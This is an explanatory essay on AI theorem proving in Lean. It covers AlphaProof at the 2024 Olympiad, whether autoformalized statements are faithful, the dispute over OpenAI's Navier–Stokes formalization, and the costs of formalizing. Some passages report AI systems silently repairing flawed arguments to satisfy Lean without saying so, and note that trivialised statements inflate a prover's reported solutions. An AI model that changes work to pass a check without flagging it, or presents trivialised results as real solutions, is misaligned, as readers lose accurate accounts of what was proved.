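Gowers has won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and an Olympiad gold. Myers has won two Olympiad golds. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that they applied the same criteria used for human contestants.

For contestants, those criteria include partial credit. vEnhance's *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) describes how the organisers agree on a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, including the marks for typical kinds of progress. A formal proof leaves much less to argue about. In Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), another online discussion, Myers explained that marking is easier if the only possible scores are 0 and 7, provided that the formal statements are correct and the answers are genuine.

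For Problems 1, 2 and 6, Gowers and Myers didn't need to look for a false step, because the kernel had already checked for one. They still had to judge what the kernel couldn't check and turn its yes-or-no verdict into a mark on the contestants' scale. Lean experts added comments to the published code, which helped them read the proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that the 2024 systems needed experts to translate their proofs back into ordinary language.

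For Problem 4, Myers's marking was also a check on the mathematics, because no independent kernel had checked AlphaGeometry 2's proof.

Mathematicians also judged how good the proofs were, but this did not affect whether Lean accepted them or how they were scored. Gowers calls the clever tricks that unlock a problem "magic keys", and *ab* + 1 in Problem 2 is a good example. He said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad* that he had expected such tricks to be beyond AlphaProof, but it had found them once or twice.

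Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gives a less favourable assessment of the solution to Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. People typically prove general properties of the function first, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly, in effect carrying out a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide resembles AlphaProof's. Epoch AI doubts that this style of proof would get far on most interesting mathematics. Both assessments can be right, since they may concern different problems. Together they suggest that a problem's difficulty for contestants is a poor guide to how much insight a machine needs to solve it.

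The total was one point below gold, and some people thought it should count as gold anyway. Ralph Furman argued in Jiang's discussion that any student who solved those four problems would have picked up at least one point on the other two. Myers disagreed, because partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to get and the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. The correct guess for Problem 5 doesn't strengthen the case for gold much. According to Epoch AI, an answer without a proof earns at most one point, and unless AlphaProof had ruled out all the other candidates, the right answer was only one guess on a list. The medal also depends on how well the contestants did, and Epoch AI notes that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years.

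### Time, computing power and translation

On the day of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for its problems. Gowers said that contestants with that much time per problem would undoubtedly have scored higher. Only the geometry solution clearly met the contest's time limit, and its seven points would not have earned a medal.

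Gowers also pointed out that the result was far beyond what earlier automatic provers could do, and that solving times would probably fall. Epoch AI considers the time limit fairly unimportant, on the grounds that the interesting question is whether a system can solve the problems at all, and that engineers can usually speed it up later. These are good reasons to take the mathematics seriously, but they don't make the comparison with human medallists fair.

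Elapsed time also doesn't show how many machines were running. In Wieser's 2024 discussion, Luigi Massacci noted that Google can do far more computation in a given number of hours than a mathematician with a laptop. Newer provers cost far less to run than AlphaProof did, but outsiders still can't easily verify how much computing power a system used. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in 2025 that the organisers could confirm that a proof was correct, but not how much computing power or human help had gone into it.

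Manual translation is the most serious of the three objections, because it gives people a chance to influence the result. Chervonyi and colleagues call the need for it a major weakness of AlphaGeometry and similar systems. They have since automated part of the work with Gemini, which correctly translated 33 of the 44 past Olympiad geometry problems that their language could express. Buzzard worries that a team can choose how to state each problem, and could privately try several versions until its system makes progress on one. He was describing a general weakness of such contests, not accusing Google DeepMind of doing this. He suggested an official Lean translation to the organisers of the 2025 Olympiad but got no reply.

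Contestants need translations too, which is one possible defence. Myers notes that they may receive the paper in up to three languages. But each language normally has just one version, shared by everyone who reads it.

A better defence is that other people can now check the formal statements, which Google DeepMind published for the three problems AlphaProof solved. Before the contest, Myers had written Lean statements of all the non-geometry candidate problems for the 2024 exam. He also wrote his own Lean solutions to those three problems, working from human proofs.

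Google DeepMind did not release its statements of the two combinatorics problems. This makes AlphaProof's failures harder to interpret, because a mistake in a statement can make a problem impossible to prove. Myers considered Problem 5 especially easy to misstate. He finished Lean solutions to both problems by December 2024. His solution to Problem 5 was longer than any Olympiad solution then in Mathlib's archive or in Compfiles, a public catalogue of competition problems in Lean, and his solution to Problem 3 was longer still. Even with correct statements, AlphaProof might have had to find very long proofs.

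## Translating problems into Lean, and whether the translation is faithful

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof's training needed far more statements than people could write. Human experts wrote about 3,500 of them, and a language model produced the other 80 million or so by translating about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language, a process called autoformalization. A translation is faithful if the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

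Lean rejects a badly formed statement, but it never sees the original problem, so it can't tell whether a translation is faithful. Ordinary notation also leaves a lot for the translator to settle. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six possible formal readings of

$$\int_a^b f(x)\,dx.$$

The integral of *f* from *a* to *b* can mean the oriented integral, which changes sign when *a* and *b* swap places, or the integral over the set of numbers from *a* to *b*. If *f* is always 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the oriented integral is −1, but the integral over the set is 0 because no number is both at least 1 and at most 0. Chervonyi and colleagues write that a translator often has to recast a problem before a formal language can express it, which takes mathematical skill as well as knowledge of the language.

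### AlphaProof's translator

Hubert and colleagues started from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems, ranging from school algebra to the Olympiad. They also explained their translations step by step for about 50 of these problems. The public Gemini model then wrote similar explanations for the existing translations. After discarding badly formatted explanations, the team had about 7,000 training examples, each with a problem, an explanation and a formal statement.

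Lean then helped to supervise the translator. For problems that already had an expert translation, the model repeatedly wrote new explanations and formal statements. A version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove each new statement equivalent to the expert's. When it succeeded, the example was added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

The finished translator produced several versions of each problem, and the team ran it again on the same problems whenever the translator improved. If a problem asked for an answer, the team collected plausible answers and inserted them into the formal statements. This work took more chip time than AlphaProof's reinforcement learning did.

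Hubert and colleagues tested the translator's accuracy on 50 Olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems. The translator submitted one statement for each, and a panel of about three Lean experts from the company judged whether it was correct. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator got 60% of the Olympiad problems and 64% of the Putnam problems right. The Olympiad percentages by subject work out to 13 of 16 correct in algebra, 10 of 13 in number theory and 7 of 21 in combinatorics. On the Putnam problems, it got 73% right in number theory, 62% in algebra and 55% in geometry.

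Each set has only 50 problems, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The figures also reflect the translator's best output, because each submission had already passed a selection process that compared several drafts by majority vote, checked their syntax, translated them back into ordinary language, and had AlphaProof quickly try to prove or disprove them.

Neither figure measures the accuracy of the 80 million training statements. Many of the training problems were presumably easier than Olympiad problems, which would raise the accuracy. But the training set included, by design, several different translations of each problem, and if these differed in meaning, at most one could be faithful.

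### AlphaGeometry 2's translator and its diagrams

For geometry, Chervonyi and colleagues prompted Gemini to translate problems instead of training a translator. They gave it several dozen problems they had translated by hand as examples. Gemini translated each new problem five times and then, in a separate request, combined the five drafts into one. In AlphaGeometry's language, for example, the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles starts with the conditions `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. The goal follows a question mark and uses the predicate `eqangle` and eight letters to state that the angles at B and C are equal.

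This method produced the 33 correct translations out of 44 mentioned earlier. On easier problems it made almost no mistakes.

AlphaGeometry 2 also needs a numerical diagram, and drawing one used to require human help when no simple construction produced the figure, as with a triangle whose incircle has centre I with IA = 2IB. The new program places the points roughly, then moves them until all the conditions hold. It turns each exact condition into a quantity that should be zero, such as AB − AC for AB = AC, and minimizes the sum of the squares. Extra penalties keep points apart and enforce requirements such as the order of points on a line. A more precise numerical method then refines the positions. On 44 Olympiad problems already in AlphaGeometry's language, the program found diagrams for 43 within an hour.

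The diagram is also a partial check on the translation. If a mistake makes the conditions contradict each other, the program can't find a diagram that satisfies them. The program treats the goal as one more condition, so it also fails if the goal is false in every diagram that meets the others.

But it is a poor test for missing conditions. If Gemini left out AB = AC above, the program would look for any triangle with two equal angles and soon find one. The mistake would show up only when DDAR failed to prove the angles equal, which isn't true of every triangle. Even then, an observer might blame the failure on the problem's difficulty.

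### Why training tolerates bad translations

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that there are positive whole numbers *x* and *y* with *x*² − 61*y*² = 1. The smallest solution is *x* = 1,766,319,049 and *y* = 226,153,980, so simple trial and error is hopeless. In Lean, the problem is the first of these statements. The second leaves out the word "positive":

```
theorem hard : ∃ x y : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x ^ 2 - 61 * y ^ 2 = 1

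theorem easy : ∃ x y : ℤ, x ^ 2 - 61 * y ^ 2 = 1
```

Now *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 will do, and the proof takes one line.

Leaving out a condition can also turn a true statement into a false one. No positive whole numbers satisfy *x*² = 61*y*², because the square root of 61 is irrational. Without the word "positive", the claim fails at *x* = *y* = 0.

AlphaProof learns nothing false from either mistake. Lean's verdict is correct for `easy` as written, and the proof is a valid example of how to prove such a statement. Once AlphaProof has mastered `easy`, the scheduler rarely picks it again. The false statement drops out even sooner, after a single disproof. Hubert and colleagues therefore count every well-formed statement as a usable training problem, whether or not it is faithful, and say that some of the mistranslations are interesting in their own right.

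Mistranslations waste the most compute when they make a problem harder. A dropped condition can leave a statement that is true but far too hard for AlphaProof to prove, or false with no counterexample that is easy to find. The scheduler then keeps assigning long searches to it. Only a fraction of the statements remained undecided by the end of training, so this waste can't have been overwhelming.

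Bad translations also distort the mix of training problems. If the translator did as badly on the combinatorics training problems as on the test problems, most of the combinatorics statements did not match the original problems. AlphaProof would then have had less practice in real Olympiad combinatorics than the size of the collection suggests. The extra translations of each problem help by raising the chance that at least one is correct, which is enough for practice.

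### When someone wants to use the theorem

This changes when the aim is to find out whether a particular claim is true. A proof of `easy` doesn't help determine whether the equation has positive solutions, and it is more misleading because the kernel accepts it.

Mistranslation is a bigger problem in automated searches through open problems, because a mistranslation that makes a problem easy also makes it likely to be solved. Suppose that 95% of the translations in a collection of 1,000 open problems in Lean are faithful, and the other 50 are accidentally trivial. If a prover solves all 50 trivial ones and 1% of the rest, it will report about 60 solutions, more than four-fifths of which don't solve the original problem.

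Mathlib's default values can cause errors that are harder to see than a missing word. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns a default where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. For example, it defines the sum of an infinite series that doesn't converge as 0.

AlphaProof solved a Putnam problem from 2000 in which positive numbers *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, ... add up to a given number *A* > 0, and the task is to find which values the sum of their squares can take. The answer is every number strictly between 0 and *A*². The Lean statement in Hubert and colleagues' supplement omits the assumption that the series converges, which is unnecessary because Lean gives a series that doesn't converge the sum 0, and *A* is greater than 0.

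If the translator had written *A* ≥ 0, the statement would still have been true on paper. Positive numbers can't add up to 0, so for *A* = 0 the sum of their squares has no possible values, which is correct because no numbers lie strictly between 0 and 0². But in Lean the statement would be false. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... doesn't converge, so Lean gives its sum as 0, and its terms satisfy the condition for *A* = 0. Their squares add up to π²/6, which is not strictly between 0 and 0².

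People also make mistakes when translating problems. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F and warn against comparing its score directly with results on other versions. A prover can expose a false statement by refuting it, as MechGeo did with some of its Olympiad problems, but a true statement that is easier than the original problem just adds a point to the score.

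In the spring of 2026, Meta announced a much more ambitious translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, quote the reaction on the Lean community's forum. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find any of those formalized statements without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

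These are forum comments on parts of the collection, not an audit of all 26 books. Still, strict marking can't explain a gap as large as 56% versus 0% for the same book. The project checked its translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI models, whereas experts read each statement when they judged AlphaProof's translator. This suggests that a translator's score means little unless we know who judged the translations.

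Such errors can also spread through a shared library. If a definition in Mathlib were wrong, the kernel would still correctly accept later theorems that followed from it, but those theorems would not mean what their readers thought.

### Ways to check a translation

Lean checks the equivalence proofs that helped to train AlphaProof's translator, which is their great advantage. But any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a prover could show that `hard` and `easy` are equivalent by proving each one separately, even though they mean very different things. The test therefore works best with a prover too weak to solve the problem itself, and may be less reliable with a stronger one. Hubert and colleagues used a version of AlphaProof with little computing power, which presumably made such separate proofs rare.

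Proving equivalence also requires an expert translation to compare against. A new problem does not have one, so the best substitute is a second translation from an independent source. If the two are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. Equivalence is weaker evidence that both are right, because two copies of one model, or two models trained on similar text, may misinterpret the problem in the same way.

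In back-translation, a model turns the Lean statement into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original problem. This doesn't require a reference version. An accurate back-translation of `easy` would be "there are whole numbers *x* and *y* with *x*² − 61*y*² = 1", and the missing "positive" would be easy to notice. Default values are more likely to be missed. The natural English for the Lean expression in the Putnam problem is "the sum of the series", which doesn't show that Lean gives a divergent series the sum 0. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation from Lean back into ordinary language also has to be faithful.

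Another approach is to prove small test lemmas about a statement before trusting it. For the equation above, a useful lemma would state that *x* = 1, *y* = 0 is not a solution. Lean could prove this for the conditions in `hard`, but not for those in `easy`. For a new definition, the tests might check a few values that every mathematician knows. The prover can also try to prove or disprove the statement itself, as AlphaProof did for its translator. If it solves a famous open problem in ten seconds, the most likely explanation is a bad translation. Tests like these take little effort and catch many blunders, but someone has to think of the right ones.

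Someone has to read the formal statement to check that the translation is faithful. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) keep a person involved in their system for translating scientific reasoning, which is made harder by specialised notation such as that of quantum mechanics. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) warns that people who don't know Lean can't know what they have formalized. The commenter adds that a bug in an ordinary program may be tolerable, but a wrong definition makes everything wrong.

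The reader doesn't have to check the proof, however long it is, because only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses determine what the kernel has certified.

### A question that no translator can always answer

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this reading perfectly. Their argument uses texts that seem to make a definite claim but may not.

Imagine a textbook that gives a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, *p*. It defines *m* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation

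$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. It then sets *r* = 1/(*m* + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The algebra is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such *m*, so *r* means nothing and the remark has no content to translate. A perfect translator would have to recognise this and decline. It can't always do so, for the following reasons:

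1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial *p* such that the equation has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. This comes from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, and nine unknowns are enough.
2. The number *m* therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Alan Turing showed that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. This question is harder still. Even with a magic device that answered Turing's question for any single input, one might have to consult it about infinitely many inputs.

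The third step only sketches why the device doesn't help, but the paper gives a full proof. It also builds a sequence of similar examples in which the question keeps getting harder, with no upper limit on the standard scale for such problems. This is the basis for its claim that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

It might seem that Lean would catch the mistake, since nobody can prove anything about a number that doesn't exist. But default values get in the way again. If *p* is *x* + *y* − *n*, every *n* has a solution, namely *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so *m* doesn't exist. Lean accepts the following translation anyway (this is a simplified form of the paper's code):

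```
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n

noncomputable def m : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (m + 1)

theorem square : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Here the set is empty, so Lean takes *m* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and the theorem holds. A test lemma would expose the problem, because `NoSolution m` should be true but is false.

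The impossibility theorem is correct, but it has less bearing on practice than the paper suggests. It rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every possible text. It doesn't establish how often a translator will fail on ordinary theorems, where the author has usually shown that the objects exist. Mathematicians can't always answer such questions either. Bastounis and colleagues call systems "doomed to mistranslate" if they guess a translation and check whether Lean accepts it. This is true if it means that the systems will be wrong about some text. Meta's textbooks are better evidence than the theorem that these systems are often wrong.

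A translator can also avoid deciding whether a suitable number exists by adding the hypothesis `h : ∃ n, NoSolution n` to the theorem. The theorem then becomes a conditional statement that the identity holds if such a number exists. This differs slightly from the textbook, whose author took the number's existence for granted, but it makes the assumption explicit.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

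The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI answered yes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and released both a written proof and a Lean formalization. An internal AI system had found the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, formalizing and checking it took a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

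Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. Their case depends on a distinction between two tasks:

- **Proving a fixed statement.** A faithful formal statement of the theorem already exists. The AI model can use a written proof as a guide, but it succeeds if Lean accepts any proof at all.
- **Translating a whole text.** The model has to translate every definition, lemma and theorem faithfully. If the aim is to validate the written proofs, the Lean proofs must also follow the same arguments.

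A model can produce a valid Lean proof from a written proof that is wrong. For example, one written proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1 incorrectly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to turn this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but this does not confirm the written proof. Requiring only that Lean accept the result encourages a model to repair a bad argument without mentioning it.

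The paper gives two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof. The first concerns an operator *N*, which differentiates a function *F* in a fixed direction, and its inverse, which undoes this. The written paper and the Lean code bound the result differently:

$$\text{written: } \lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le C_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le K_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+5}}.$$

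The symbol ‖*F*‖ with subscript *C*ᵐ is the largest size that *F* and its derivatives up to order *m* reach. The Lean bound is weaker than the written one because it requires *m* + 5 derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the result, while the written one requires *m* + 4.

This difference is no reason to doubt the written lemma. Both arguments break *F* into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. The contributions shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the written proof and like the inverse fourth power in Lean. In two dimensions, the sum is finite for any power above two, so three is enough. Lean's version uses a higher power than necessary, but the kernel accepted the whole proof, so the final theorem evidently doesn't need the sharper bound.

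The second example goes deeper. A flow that breaks down settles the problem only if no other flow with the same starting conditions stays smooth, so the written proof includes a lemma on uniqueness. It takes two possible flows and shows that the difference between them is zero. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a region of size *R*. With *B* for the size of the difference within the region and *A* for the size of its gradient, the bounds are:

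$$\text{written: } \frac{C}{R}\left[(B+1)B^{1/2}+R^{-3/4}B^{3/4}\right],$$

$$\text{Lean: } C\left[(B^{1/2}+1)\left(\frac{A}{R}+\frac{1}{R^2}\right)+R^{-7/4}B^{3/4}\right].$$

The written bound doesn't contain *A*, and Bastounis and colleagues explain that it can't be recovered from the Lean bound. The arguments also differ. The written proof cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, but has to bring in the gradient to do so. This is probably typical of AI formalization. A paper can cite a difficult result in half a line, but a Lean proof can use it only if it is already in a library or someone proves it, so there is a strong reason to look for an easier route.

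GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of these discrepancies in just over three minutes, although the prompts had told it that the researchers suspected a mistranslation. Bastounis and colleagues then worked through the details. After a preliminary look, they also expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

The paper disputes that the Lean proof corresponds to the written proof. It accepts that the Lean code, as checked by the kernel, shows the theorem to be correct, and it explicitly makes no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

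That correspondence doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The kernel checks every lemma as the Lean proof states it, whether or not the same lemma appears in a PDF. Certifying the theorem takes only a faithful statement and faithful definitions. OpenAI also promised little more than this. The introduction to its collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes formalizations of the "results" in the two papers. The Next Web called the collection a formalization of the argument, and the discrepancies undermine that description rather than OpenAI's.

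The important question is therefore whether the final statement is right. According to OpenAI, the Lean files prove that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. They also prove a similar result for flows that repeat in space. OpenAI says these results match two of the alternatives in the official description of the prize problem, and provides instructions for checking the files with `comparator`. But someone still has to confirm that the trusted statement used by `comparator`, including its definitions of terms such as "smooth" and "kinetic energy", matches the official problem. A commenter on Computational Complexity thought a mistake in that statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, but Bastounis and colleagues don't report a mistake there.

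OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* runs to more than a hundred pages, and mathematicians who want to understand why the flow breaks down will read it rather than the Lean code. Its written lemmas still need peer review. For example, someone who wants to reuse the bound with four extra derivatives will have to check the written argument, because Lean has only confirmed the bound with five.

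## What formalization costs

The word "formalization" covers several kinds of work, from stating a theorem to reviewing the result, and their costs have changed very differently since the 2024 Olympiad:

| Cost | Who pays | How often | Around 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the theorem | Experts, or whoever runs an AI translator | Once per theorem | People wrote any statement that mattered | AI drafts most statements, and people write or read the important ones |
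| Building the definitions it needs | Mathlib's volunteers and donors, and now AI companies | Once per concept, if others can reuse it | Gaps kept some subjects out of Lean | AI can fill gaps, though often only for special cases |
| Translating the proof | Whoever wants it certified | Once per proof, plus repairs | Months or years of work for a hard theorem | Days or hours of computing |
| Running the checker | Whoever owns the machines | At every attempt and every recheck | Cheap | Cheap for short proofs, hours for the longest |
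| Human review | Experts | Once per statement or definition, and again if it changes | Small beside the cost of translation | Often the largest cost left |

AlphaProof's training involved no translation of proofs, because AlphaProof searches for proofs directly in Lean. People who have a proof in ordinary language need to translate it before a proof checker can check it. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, October 2025) reported that translating a theorem together with its proof still took human intervention in practice.

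### How much longer a formal proof is

Lean needs many steps that a proof for human readers skips. The usual measure of the difference is the de Bruijn factor, after N. G. de Bruijn, a Dutch pioneer of proof checking:

$$\text{de Bruijn factor}=\frac{\text{size of the compressed formal text}}{\text{size of the compressed ordinary text}}.$$

Compressing both files removes differences in length that come only from how symbols are typed. For instance, the symbol ⇔ takes 15 characters in the typesetting language TeX but may take only three in a proof checker.

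Freek Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* lists measured ratios of formal to informal text size, from 0.44 for a page of number theory to 8.8 for a page of topology. Wiedijk puts the typical ratio at around four, apparently because people pick texts that suit their system. A short Lean proof from 2020 had a ratio of about five.

The factor leaves out whatever a proof takes for granted, which is a great deal in research mathematics. The 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills 129 printed pages. Anthropic's Lean version has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 per printed page. Those lines include proofs of deep theorems by Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others that the printed proof only cites. But some of the length is waste. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that, by Claude's own count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word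 copies of declarations found elsewhere.

### What it cost people

The factor of four measures length and understates the effort. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate by Wiedijk and Henk Barendregt that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week. Verifying software has been no easier. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of C. According to *leanstral and the economics of proof* (Brendan, 2026), verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of C.

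Formalization could go much faster when enough experts worked together. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* recounts how a team led by the mathematician Terence Tao formalized the main result of a 33-page paper in three weeks in late 2023. Few projects could attract that kind of help. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below a large number. Software engineers worked through its list of goals in a few free weekend hours, until a funded workshop finished the rest in five eight-hour days.

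The human baseline for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London, which is funded from October 2024 to September 2029. The goal for those five years is to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. Those results will be assumed for the time being, so even meeting the goal would leave the formal proof incomplete.

### Days instead of years

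The strong form of the prime number theorem puts a tighter bound on the error in the theorem's approximation. The start-up Math, Inc. announced in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) that it had formalized the strong form in three weeks with an AI agent called Gauss. The formalization has about 25,000 lines of Lean and around 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss wrote most of it, but Math, Inc. credits people with scaffolding and with reviewing key lemmas and strategies. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) asked Lean users what would make such a tool useful to them, and one of the first people to reply remarked on the "monster proof bodies".

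Gauss then took over a project that people had worked on for two years. The sphere packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill space, and Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions in 2016. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing her solution. With other volunteers they wrote about 20,000 lines of Lean and a blueprint, a plan that breaks the proof into small steps. In five days Gauss filled in everything that was missing, which brought the project to 80,000 lines. The team had expected to need six more months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

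For the 24-dimensional case, Gauss had no blueprint. It started from the published paper and produced about 120,000 lines, Scientific American reports, in two weeks. (EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives over 200,000 lines for this case, but Math, Inc. gives roughly that figure for the whole project.)

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, in August 2026, was larger still, by a factor of more than sixty. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. Dozens of Claude agents did the rest in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of statements. One agent can prove a theorem by assuming the statements below it in the graph while other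 agents work on proving them.

The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, and nobody had to review them all to trust the last one. A false intermediate statement can't be proved, and one that is true but too weak won't be enough to prove the theorem that depends on it. Either mistake only wastes time. To waste less of it, the agents checked one another's statements before working on them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove it.

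In October 2026 the delay between finding a proof and formalizing it fell to one day. An OpenAI model had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and finished formalizing it in Lean the next day. Two days earlier, it had equally quickly formalized its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI put both manuscripts on GitHub and left it to researchers to explain the mathematics.

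### What the computing costs

Cook estimates how long people would have needed for OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. At 40 hours per textbook page, and supposing that a research page takes 20 times as much effort, the total is

$$166 \times 40 \times 20 = 132{,}800 \text{ person-hours}.$$

Since OpenAI's formalization took 17 hours, Cook calls this a saving of four orders of magnitude. But that figure compares hours of human labour with elapsed time on an unknown number of machines. A reader of Cook's blog guesses, without giving a source, that the computing cost one to two million dollars, and estimates that people would have cost about ten times as much. If so, the saving in money was much smaller than the saving in time. The factor of 20 is also a supposition. Without it, the human estimate falls to 6,640 hours, or more than three years' work for one person.

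Companies rarely publish the price of formalization by itself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the tokens needed to find ten new results at roughly $2,000, but that figure excludes the Lean certificates the model wrote afterwards. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI reports that finding the proof took about 88 hours. The Lean work added roughly a fifth to the elapsed time.

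Anthropic reports that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens. Simon Willison, a programmer, estimates that 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at public prices, or $50 per million. At that rate, Claude's six billion would cost $300,000. This figure is rough because Claude is a different company's model and the calculation leaves out the text the agents read. Smaller results need much less. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes) in three days using three personal subscriptions.

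Running the checker takes a noticeable amount of computing time only for giant proofs. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours. Most of that time probably goes into running tactics, because the con-leche kernel checks all of Mathlib in under two minutes, and Mathlib has roughly a sixth as many lines as the Fermat proof.

### Paying for definitions

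The main theorem of the sphere packing project is short:

```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

Viazovska's theorem says that the greatest possible density of a sphere packing in eight dimensions equals the density of the E8 packing, which puts a ball at every point of a particular lattice. To be sure that the Lean statement says the same, a reader has to follow a chain of definitions, starting with what a packing is and how to measure its density. In the Lean code printed in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), each ball has radius `S.separation / 2`, half the minimum distance between centres. If the `/ 2` were missing, the balls of the E8 packing would overlap and cover all of space, both sides of the equation would equal 1, and the theorem would be almost trivial.

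People had written these definitions before Gauss started. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, when the proof was finished, the project's maintainers checked that Gauss hadn't changed any of the definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that it contained no obvious metaprogramming tricks. These checks did not require them to follow 60,000 lines of argument.

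The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes even less reading, since it involves only whole numbers and powers. The build also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from Anthropic's, so an odd definition in the middle of the proof cannot weaken the result. Several definitions in the middle are narrow, and Claude proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the cases the argument required. The project's documentation includes a warning against citing them as the general theorems. Someone who wants Ribet's theorem for another purpose will have to generalise Claude's version or start again.

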